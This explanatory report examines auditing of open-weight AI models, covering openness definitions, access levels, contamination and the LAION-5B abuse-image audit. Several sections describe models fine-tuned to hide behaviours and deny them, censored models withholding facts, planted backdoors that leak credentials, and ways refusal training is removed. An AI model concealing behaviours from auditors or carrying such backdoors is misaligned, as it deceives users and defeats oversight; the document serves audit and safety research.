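# Open-weight AI releases: outside audit, loss of control and evaluation before release

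## What does an open release contain, and what counts as an audit?

In an open release, a developer publishes an AI model's files so that outsiders can download the model and run it on their own computers. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the files of their strongest models on their own servers, and customers send in questions and get answers back. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China, and research institutes such as Ai2 in Seattle, publish files that anyone can copy. People call all of these releases "open", though some developers publish far more than others. How much a developer publishes determines what outsiders can check and what they can change without the developer's knowledge.

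### The parts of a release

A language model starts as a very large set of arbitrary numbers. In training, the developer feeds it text, compares its guess at the next word with the real next word, and adjusts the numbers to improve the guesses. The final numbers are the weights, and they determine how the model turns input into output. Training is expensive, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the weights are its result. Anyone who copies them gets that result without paying for the training. To run them, a user also needs the architecture (the layout of the calculation) and inference code (the program that carries it out).

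The other parts concern how the developer got there:

- Training data is the text, code, images and other material that the developer trained the model on. It includes the smaller sets of examples and human ratings that developers use near the end to shape the model's manner and its refusals.
- Training code is the software that cleans the data and runs the training, together with the settings the developer chose.
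- Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights that the developer saved along the way. With them a researcher can see at what point in training an ability or a bad habit appeared.
- Documentation usually means a technical report, a model card (a summary of the model's intended uses, test results and known risks) and sometimes a data card, which does the same for a dataset.

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) found that most developers of "open" models released only the architecture and the final weights. The accompanying reports often gave little information about where the training data came from. A model released this way is open-weight, while a fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and documentation.

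Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, is a recent example of a large open-weight model. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, first offered it as a hosted service in July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July with a 47-page technical report, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3开放日*, also lists three pieces of engineering software used in training, including a system of sealed-off environments in which AI agents practise tasks. This is more than many developers release, but Moonshot kept back the complete training data and parts of the training process, as Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* noted. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, labels the model "open-weight".

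The newest models in Ai2's OLMo line are fully open. *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) announced five small models with their training data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them saved every 1,000 training steps. The smallest model's main training run takes about a day on one machine with eight processors, so a university group could repeat it from the start.

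The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion weights, about a thousandth of K3's number, so the two releases differ in scale as well as openness. Larger fully open models exist. Ai2 had already published models of 7 and 32 billion weights in November 2025, and Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes that release as including full training data, code, checkpoints and logs. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reported that the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released the K2 Horizon family on similar terms in September 2026, and that its largest model has 375 billion weights, which is still less than a seventh of K3's number.

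### Two definitions of openness

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the long-settled definition of open source software, published a version for AI in October 2024. Under the Open Source AI Definition 1.0, a system qualifies if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and what the definition calls "data information", because those freedoms mean little without these materials.

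Data information is a description of the training data, detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, and explain where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also list where others can get any data that is public or on sale. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* adds that developers must share any data they legally can. Data they cannot share, such as patient records, may stay private if the description is thorough.

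This exception is the most disputed part of the definition. The Initiative argues that laws which permit training on a text often forbid sharing it, and that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of medicine. It also argues that people who modify a finished model mostly work from the weights and code and seldom need the original data. Opponents reply that without the data nobody can fully reproduce a system or establish that it is secure. Days after the definition came out, Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) still counted data sharing among the contentious questions. The opponents have a point about auditing that the medical example does not answer: an outsider cannot directly check a developer's description of a hidden dataset.

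The Model Openness Framework of White and colleagues sorts releases by how complete they are. It lists 17 components and groups them into three cumulative classes. On data, the classes differ sharply:

- Class III, "Open Model", is the entry level. The developer publishes the architecture, final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card. A summary of the data is enough.
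- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the data used in evaluation. The training data can stay private.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and the intermediate checkpoints. The datasets may carry any licence or none.

The framework is therefore looser than the definition in its lowest class and stricter in its highest. A Class III developer can say much less about its data than the Open Source Initiative would accept, while a Class I developer has to provide the datasets or, for raw data already online, links and the code that processed it. White and colleagues acknowledge that Class III does not give outsiders enough to confirm all of a developer's claims. Developers also classify their own models, and the framework depends on other people to dispute wrong labels.

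Both schemes take the licence into account. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. White and colleagues exclude any release whose licence has such restrictions, so K3 would not qualify even for Class III, although anyone can download it. It would also fail the Open Source AI Definition, because some users must ask permission. Among the older models that volunteers checked against the definition, OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia passed, and Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not.

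Both schemes set licence requirements that a release either meets or fails. Releases differ by degree in their completeness, which is what an auditor mostly cares about, and White and colleagues warn readers not to take their classes for degrees of openness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes both schemes as treating openness as a spectrum, which is not quite right.

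### What an audit examines

An audit is an examination of a model, or of claims about it, by people independent of its developer. It can cover the model's behaviour, how the developer made the model, or what the developer has said about it. Questions have already arisen about all three in K3's case.

An examiner audits a model's behaviour by giving it tasks and recording what it does. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3 was far behind the leading models at cyber operations in an independent British test. Examiners can do much of this work on a hosted model, without its weights.

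US officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a technique known as distillation. Digital Trends reported in July that the company had not publicly responded. The published weights do not settle the matter, because they don't list the training texts and one model may resemble another for several reasons. A complete record of the training data would bear directly on the accusation.

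In Moonshot's own benchmark results, K3 scores close to Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone with enough hardware can now rerun the benchmarks that are public. Moonshot also reported results on nearly 20 test sets of its own, which outsiders cannot rerun unless it publishes them. White and colleagues' Model Openness Framework requires developers that build their own tests to publish them in full, so that others can validate the results.

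### Fine-tuning, safeguards and levels of access

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on a smaller set of examples, to change its behaviour. It costs far less than the original training, and people use it for ordinary purposes, such as improving how well a model handles a language that its developer neglected.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, or staff who watch for abuse and close accounts. When a developer publishes weights, only the built-in safeguards are included, and fine-tuning can undo them. Özcan and colleagues say this takes minimal cost and effort. It can also happen by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data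 weakened a model's refusals.

An auditor may have anything from a chat window to the developer's full records:

| Level of access | What the auditor can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: send inputs, read outputs | Test behaviour; compare it with the developer's claims | The internal computations; often, whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter |
| Fine-tuning through a hosted service | Also test how behaviour changes after further training, within the host's limits | The weights; any change that the host forbids |
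| White-box: inspect and change the weights and internal computations | Study how the model arrives at an answer; fine-tune freely; test it with its safeguards removed | What the developer trained it on |
| Data and records: datasets, training code, checkpoints, logs | Look for the source of a behaviour in the data; check claims about how the developer made the model | The finished model's behaviour, unless the auditor can also run it |

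The first three levels build on one another. The last is separate, and an auditor could have it without the weights, for instance by reading a developer's records under a confidentiality agreement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly distinguished types of access by purpose, noting that training data may help to explain a model's outputs, while replicating the model requires access to nearly everything.

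Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that a provider can change a hosted model without notice, and that an interface can hide filters layered over it. An auditor with only black-box access may therefore report on a model that has changed by the time anyone reads the report, or attribute to the model safe behavior that a filter produces. A downloaded copy stays the same for as long as the auditor keeps it.

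But an auditor who can download a model may not be able to run it. K3's weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. Solaiman and colleagues priced an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor with 141 gigabytes of memory, at about $32,000 in early 2025. Ten of them would cost about $320,000 and would only just hold the weights, with no memory left to run the model. Renting machines is cheaper for a short study, but in practice auditors still need a budget for white-box access to the largest open-weight models.

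### Who can examine a model, and who can use it without limits

The phrase "open or closed" conflates two questions: who can examine a model closely, and who can use and change it without anyone being able to stop them. When the weights are published, anyone with the hardware can do both.

The answers can differ. A developer can let chosen auditors work on the weights under contract and publish nothing, which is known as structured access. A popular chatbot can have millions of users while hardly anyone outside the company can examine the model. A licence like K3's is meant to let everyone examine the model but require some companies to get permission to sell it. Licences are a weak way to restrict use. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's terms prohibited it. The Open Source AI Definition requires the freedom to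 use a system for any purpose, so a licence that bars even a harmful use does not qualify. The Open Source Initiative regards safety rules as a separate discussion.

The case for openness as a form of oversight rests mainly on the first question, and the fear of misuse on the second. A developer can allow close examination without allowing unlimited use, so it matters how much of an audit's benefit depends on publication to everyone and how much an auditor could get from private access.

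It matters more because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward. It can delete the download page or release a corrected version, but existing copies keep working and their owners need not update. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional", even though some of them work at Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its GLM models. If an outside auditor finds a dangerous ability a month after release, the auditor can publish the finding, but nobody can withdraw the model.

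A developer can therefore withhold the weights in response to such a finding only before it publishes them. Can evaluation before release offset the marginal risk of a release, meaning the harm it adds to what existing models already make possible? If so, which tests and safeguards are needed, in what order should people get access, and who should have the authority to require these measures?

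## What can outside auditors learn from the weights alone?

An auditor with black-box access, such as a chat window, can learn what a model does only on the prompts they try. With the weights, they can also examine the calculation behind each answer and change the model to see what happens. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that serious audits need access to the weights. At the time, as far as the public knew, developers of the leading closed models had given outside auditors little more than black-box access. Later experiments support part of the paper's argument but complicate the rest.

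### What a clean test proves

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 prompts at random from a large collection of ordinary requests, and the model answers all of them harmlessly. If the model fails on a share *p* of such requests, the chance of no failures in 3,000 prompts is (1 − *p*)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. With no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

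A rate just under 0.1% still means almost 1,000 harmful answers in a million requests. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million answers, all graded and none harmful.

The bigger weakness is that the limit applies only to prompts from the same collection. Someone who wants a harmful answer tries odd phrasings until one works, rather than picking prompts at random. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain code word, and no prompt in the collection contains it, then 3,000 clean answers, or even three million, are no evidence about that behaviour.

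Casper and colleagues also point out, more generally, that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. Auditors have to guess which inputs to try, and their usual tests have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and backdoors (behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger).

Black-box access has other weaknesses. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain an answer helps little, because its explanation tends not to match the process that produced the answer. When a black-box test finds a fault, the main remedy available is further training on the failed examples, which may not remove the cause.

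### What gradients, activations and fine-tuning add

With the weights, an auditor can search for failures instead of waiting for one to turn up. The main tool is the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the result of a calculation would change if each input rose slightly. Developers use gradients in training to decide how to adjust the weights. An auditor can hold the weights fixed and use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt would make a particular harmful answer more likely.

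Using gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail works best on image models, because a pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount and a word can't. One common method for language models therefore uses the gradient to shortlist promising word replacements, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and human testers or random sampling would be unlikely to find them. Casper and colleagues report that researchers built several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on open-weight models and then used them on the closed models, which attackers can also do.

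Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. An auditor can alter them directly instead of searching for words that would have the same effect, which makes some failures easier to find. If a model still behaves safely when its activations are altered, that is stronger evidence of safety than if it has only withstood hostile prompts. But the test can be too harsh, because the auditor may push the model into an internal state that no real prompt would produce.

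An auditor can also read a model's activations, its internal numbers, without altering them. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. With black-box access, an auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers, but matching answers only show that the model wasn't sycophantic on those prompts. With activations, the auditor can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using the user's politics at all.

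That would be good evidence, but auditors will rarely get it. A capable model given the statement "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact in its activations, because the fact is needed to follow the conversation. The classifier will therefore detect it whether or not the model panders to anyone.

A third method is fine-tuning, which lets auditors look for abilities that developers trained the model not to reveal. A small number of new examples can bring those abilities back. This is especially relevant to evaluation before an open release, because users will be able to fine-tune the model too.

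Research on open weights has shown that refusal training is shallow. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites findings that gradient searches can produce prompts that defeat refusals, that removing a single direction from a model's activations can switch refusals off, and that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. The company says researchers understand this only because they could study open weights. That is probably too strong, because auditors with private access could have run the same experiments. Thinking Machines also publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in the claim.

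### Do auditors do better with internal access?

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B into 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

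| Tools available to the agent | Share of runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers begun on the model's behalf | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus "honesty steering" of activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box methods, in which a second AI model writes a wide range of inputs. Tools that read or alter activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than ordinary chat on the models trained more thoroughly not to confess. Honesty steering, which pushes activations in a direction associated with honest answers, made results worse because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

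Internal access helped in some cases. With chat alone, the agent identified a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features people can interpret, it succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

These results suggest that white-box access does not automatically make an audit better, but they do not show that auditors can do without the weights. None of the tools used gradients to search for failures or fine-tuned the target, the techniques for which Casper and colleagues have the strongest case. The best black-box tools also require the auditor to feed the model raw text or write the start of its answer, which anyone with the weights can do but a hosted service may not allow. The agent also made poor use of its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-continuation tool, the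 agent did not use it.

It is also unclear how far this applies to behaviours that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that make their models easier to audit than models that acquired their faults naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the same doubt about such experiments in general.

Auditors can reasonably start with black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that these tests are the minimum for an informative audit, that they work on any kind of model, and that their results reflect how a system would behave in practice. They also carry less risk of leaking a developer's secrets, though this advantage disappears once the developer has published the weights.

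### Getting the same result twice

An audit is more useful if somebody else can check it, but a provider can change a hosted model or take it offline. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) cite a test in which models had to say whether numbers were prime. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, and performance on the test shifted by as much as 60%. The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 are now offline, so nobody can rerun the test on them.

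Michaelov and colleagues divide the trouble with closed models into three problems. Published weights go a long way towards solving each of them, but not always the whole way:

| Problem with a hosted model | What the weights solve | What requires more |
|---|---|---|
| Versioning: the model behind a name can change or disappear | A saved copy stays the same | Exact repetition also depends on the software, hardware and numerical precision |
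| Credit assignment: an answer may owe something to filters, hidden instructions or web search | The auditor can run the model by itself | An audit of the whole product needs its other components |
| Information restriction: the service returns only text | The auditor gets all the probabilities and activations | Tracing a behaviour to its origin often takes training data or checkpoints |

Michaelov and colleagues describe a test that requires seeing the probability a model assigns to each word. A camper has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. "Leaves" would be an unusual choice and "water" an impossible one, so the auditor checks whether the model ranks "leaves" above "water". Text output alone shows only the word the model produced, and asking the model which word is more plausible tests a different skill. Most methods for estimating a model's confidence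 in a medical diagnosis also rely on these probabilities.

A hosted model is good enough for some purposes. A single dangerous answer shows that the model can produce one, even if the provider changes the model the next day. Researchers who want to know how a popular chatbot affects people should study it as people use it, filters included. Claims about how often a model fails, or whether it is safer than another, need a model that stays the same. Even with open weights, auditors should keep a copy of the file and record the date and source of the download, because the developer can replace or remove the posted version.

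### Censorship in Qwen and DeepSeek models

Political censorship in Chinese models is a real concealed behaviour that auditors can study without having to plant one. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, examined two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and chose 90 for the main test from those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts from an OpenAI model's answers, checked them with a Google model, and counted how many the Qwen models stated.

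The smaller Qwen model, with 8 billion weights, supplied 26% of the facts when the researchers pooled ten answers to each question. After they fine-tuned it on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, the figure rose to 73%. The new examples contained none of the facts, so the model must have learned them in its original training and then learned to withhold them. An auditor who saw only the first figure could easily have concluded that the model didn't know many of the facts it was withholding.

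The models also became more truthful with two simpler methods. The researchers either had them continue plain text outside the usual chat format or first showed them 16 accurate answers to unrelated questions. Both methods also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. No method got rid of false answers entirely.

The researchers chose the questions because Qwen answered them badly, so the 26% does not measure how much it censors in general. The list of facts also depends on what two American models accept as true. Neither point undermines the comparison before and after fine-tuning, which used the same questions and list both times.

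Counting refusals can miss censorship that takes the form of false answers. *R1dacted* (2025) reports a strong pattern of censorship in DeepSeek's R1, based on 10,030 prompts assembled to study it. QwQ-32B, another model from Alibaba's Qwen team, clearly refused only 13 of the same prompts, mostly ones about Tiananmen. That low count doesn't show that QwQ-32B was uncensored. Casademunt and colleagues found that the later Qwen3 models often gave false answers where they might have refused.

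Because this censorship is in the weights, it can also affect other companies' products. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that anyone who builds a product on DeepSeek's weights may pass its restrictions on to users who don't know about them.

### What auditors can still miss

Interpretability tools can explain only part of what happens inside a large model. Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody knew how to scale up a thorough analysis, and newer audits support this. Casademunt and colleagues tried a sparse autoencoder on the censored models, but most of its features only tracked particular words. An auditor who finds nothing wrong inside a model may therefore still have missed a problem.

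Computing costs further restrict these methods. Casademunt and colleagues limited their main study to models that fit on a single processor, and they dropped fine-tuning and activation methods for the three larger models because of their size. The most powerful open-weight models may therefore get only black-box tests, even though their weights are public. Shared facilities can help. Michaelov and colleagues mention the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart, which give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models.

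Testing can miss hidden behaviours entirely. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five black-box techniques never detected a planted loyalty when the auditor did not already know whom the model favoured.

An auditor also needs to know where the file came from, because someone may have altered it between the developer's release and the auditor's download. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes how the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to put a backdoor into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the altered model ran inside a coding tool, the trigger caused it to hand over the project's credentials. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights.

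Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies, which Scovetta (2026) announced that October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security, they advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", since tests of how a model behaves cannot establish which model it is. They recommend cryptographic signatures. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone who downloads the file can recompute the fingerprint and check it against the signature. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. They advise companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

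Auditors should check a model file before they open it, because some files can run hidden code as they load. F5 Labs, a security firm, warns that scans by download sites do not guarantee that a file is safe.

A valid signature confirms who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. It cannot show what the publisher built the model from, or rule out a backdoor, whether the developer inserted it or it came in with the training data. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) argues that a publisher's name and country are poor guides to a model's technical origin. For example, DeepSeek published a model made by training Meta's Llama on the outputs of DeepSeek's own R1. Casademunt and colleagues found that this model gave false answers on censored topics far less often than R1 did. Cisco proposes that buyers ask for a list of a model's components and verify it by technical means.

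## What do training data and code add to an audit?

A model's weights contain no list of the texts the developer trained it on. An auditor who has only the weights can learn a great deal about how the model behaves and still be unable to tell whether the developer trained it on the test questions, whether the training data included illegal or private material, where a particular behaviour came from, or whether the developer applied the filters it describes.

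Researchers have tried to tell from a model's outputs whether it was trained on a text, for instance by measuring how much probability it assigns to the words. If a model reproduces a long, unusual passage word for word, it was almost certainly trained on it, but failure to reproduce the passage doesn't rule that out. DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models come with weights but no training data, and *Test of Time* (2025) concludes that nobody can prove whether a given document was in their training sets.

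For *Critical Confabulation* (2025), researchers needed to know whether a model had already seen their collection of unpublished texts. They knew of no reliable detection method that worked on every model, so they chose OLMo-2, an earlier fully open model from Ai2, and searched its entire training set for every sentence in the collection.

### Were the test questions in the training data?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. If those questions are in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may score higher than its ability warrants. *Gaperon* (2025) estimated that 24% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, appeared word for word in OLMo-2's training data, compared with 1% for the first OLMo.

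The 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2 scored 6.2 percentage points higher on those questions than on the others. This gap doesn't by itself show that the score is inflated, because Meta's Llama-3.1-8B also did better on the same questions, by 10.9 points in science and technical subjects and 14.2 in the humanities. Llama, whose training data Meta has not published, may have trained on the same web pages, or the questions may be easier. *Gaperon* leaves both explanations open. An auditor can use training data to find which questions a model could have seen, but needs an experiment to measure how much that helped.

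Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They searched all the data Ai2 had used for the later stages of training, plus a 1% sample of the much larger first-stage data. One task in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained a function that does this with different names and a different method, so a search for matching text would miss it.

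The researchers converted every text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. For each test question, they took up to 500 close matches and had one of Google's Gemini models judge whether learning to solve the matched training item would be enough to solve the question. A stronger Gemini model rechecked the pairs the first accepted. They found at least one such duplicate for every MBPP question and for 76% of the questions in a test drawn from CodeForces, a programming-contest site.

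Spiesberger and colleagues call these shares lower bounds because they did not search everything and the first judge missed some real duplicates. But that judge also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that humans had rejected. With 500 candidates per question, one wrong acceptance that survived the second check would be enough to count the question as contaminated. The true shares could therefore be lower, although 100% is plausible for exercises as simple as MBPP's.

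To measure the effect, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. Fine-tuning on texts that were merely similar to MuSR questions barely changed the score. A related detective-story test showed no gain either, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it, so that comparison is weak.

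In a more realistic version, only 4 in every 10,000 training items were duplicates, the rate the researchers estimated for real training data. Scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. The researchers had found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so the result shows how much contamination at that rate can raise a score, not that Olmo 3's own MuSR score was inflated.

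### Did the developer apply the filters it describes?

Developers commonly say that they remove test questions from their training data. When the data and code are public, an auditor can rerun the filter and look for anything it missed. Ai2 had filtered Olmo 3's data in the usual way, but Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, copied word for word into the data for one late stage of training. Ai2 had reported results on that benchmark. It has since corrected the error, which outsiders could find only because the dataset was public.

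A developer can also apply a filter exactly as described and still miss most of the problem. Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt several published filters and ran them on the reworded duplicates they had found:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| OpenAI's, for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Ai2's, for Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
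| Every method they tried, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Most of these filters look for matching strings of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on the K2 Horizon models, describes a similar scan. The developers searched all their training data for runs of eight words shared with any of 208 benchmarks. They removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. They acknowledge that the scan misses paraphrases and translations.

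In the most contaminated part of the K2 data, 0.026% of documents had matches. Such a low share is poor reassurance, because the realistic MuSR experiment produced its 10-point gain with duplicates making up only 0.04% of the training items. The two percentages measure different kinds of overlap, so they do not show that K2's scores are inflated, but an auditor should ask what share of the test questions appeared in the data.

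An auditor could check other filters in the same way, including those some developers use to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.

### How outsiders found abuse images in LAION-5B

The clearest case of outsiders finding illegal material in training data involves LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, published by the German nonprofit LAION. Each entry had a caption and calculated values, including a score for how likely the image was to be sexually explicit. Anyone training a model on the dataset had to download the images from the links. Developers used parts of the dataset to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of open-weight image generators.

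LAION had filtered the links but knew its filters were imperfect. AI Incident Database's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), reprinted from the news site 404 Media, quotes LAION's lead engineer telling a researcher in 2021 that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 somebody reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, and one of the dataset's engineers replied seven months later. Outsiders can find problems in a published dataset, but somebody still has to act on their reports.

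After a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began a systematic search in September 2023. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods to look for child sexual abuse material, or CSAM. US law does not allow researchers like him to view such images, so his team had to identify them without looking. He described the procedure to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

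1. The team took the entries that LAION's own scores rated most likely to be explicit and sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA reduces an image to a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images.
2. They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could legally look at the images and rule out mistakes.
3. LAION-5B also included a numerical description of each image's content. The team used it to find entries similar to the confirmed images, which gave them hundreds of thousands of new candidates to send to PhotoDNA.
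4. To find abuse images that nobody had catalogued, they ran a classifier made by Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and sent its top results to the Canadian centre.
5. Finally, they compared exact fingerprints in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

The search found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked. Thiel guessed that there were two to five times as many as his team had found.

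LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2024) later complained that it had first heard of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, because security researchers normally warn the people responsible before they go public, and a warning would have let LAION remove the links sooner.

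### Cleaning the dataset

LAION removed about 65 million entries that its filters rated suspicious, so that the illegal links would be hidden among many others. Many people had kept copies of the old version, and if LAION had deleted only the illegal links, anyone who compared the two versions would have had a list of links to abuse images.

To find the illegal links, LAION compared its records with 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, along with others that Thiel supplied. It did not need to open any images, because it had already computed fingerprints for the whole dataset in early 2023. It found 2,236 matches, including Stanford's 1,008. On 30 August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion entries. Users must state their affiliation before downloading it.

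The original dataset could have contained more than 2,236 abuse images. LAION calls that number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but a fingerprint list can match only images that the child-protection organisations had already catalogued.

Other outsiders found private material in the dataset that was legal to view. Human Rights Watch (2024) identified photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, which LAION had collected without the families' knowledge. LAION said that only some of the links the organisation reported led to private information, but it removed them all as a precaution.

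### The models trained on it

Cleaning the dataset did not change models that developers had already trained. Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5, often to make them better at generating explicit images, and told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models. In his report, he urged websites to stop offering versions without safety measures. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024, when Runway ML took it down. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of old research models.

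Another group, Comfy-Org, then uploaded an identical copy. Its *Stable Diffusion v1.5* says the group is preserving the copy for technical reasons such as testing older models. A case study by Thorn, which Partnership on AI (2024) published in November 2024, found that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate child abuse images in dark-web communities devoted to the subject.

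Thiel's report says the abuse images in LAION-5B probably had some influence on this, but that their presence does not necessarily mean they changed the model's output much. A model that has learned from explicit pictures of adults and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two. Removing every illegal image from the training set would therefore not have been enough to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 safe. The data audit still helped in assessing the model's safety, because it also showed that the developers had trained on both kinds of legal image.

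### Why nobody could have checked a closed dataset

Each step of Thiel's search depended on the published dataset. His team needed the links, the explicitness scores, the numerical descriptions and the fingerprints, none of which can be recovered from a model's weights. Thiel told Hendrix that the analysis was possible only because of openness about the training material. He suspected that closed image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders could not check.

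A closed developer can examine its own data. Google's Imagen team audited LAION-400M, a smaller LAION dataset, and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google says it used the dataset only for a first research model, which it never released. The audit seems to have been honest, but outsiders know about it only because the team chose to report it.

Publishing data also exposes a developer to criticism that more secretive developers avoid. Thiel thought newer versions of Stable Diffusion had improved, but he noted that some of the change had come while the developers disclosed less about how they trained the models. If open developers take all the blame for problems that closed ones probably share, others will have a reason to publish less.

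### Tracing an answer to its source

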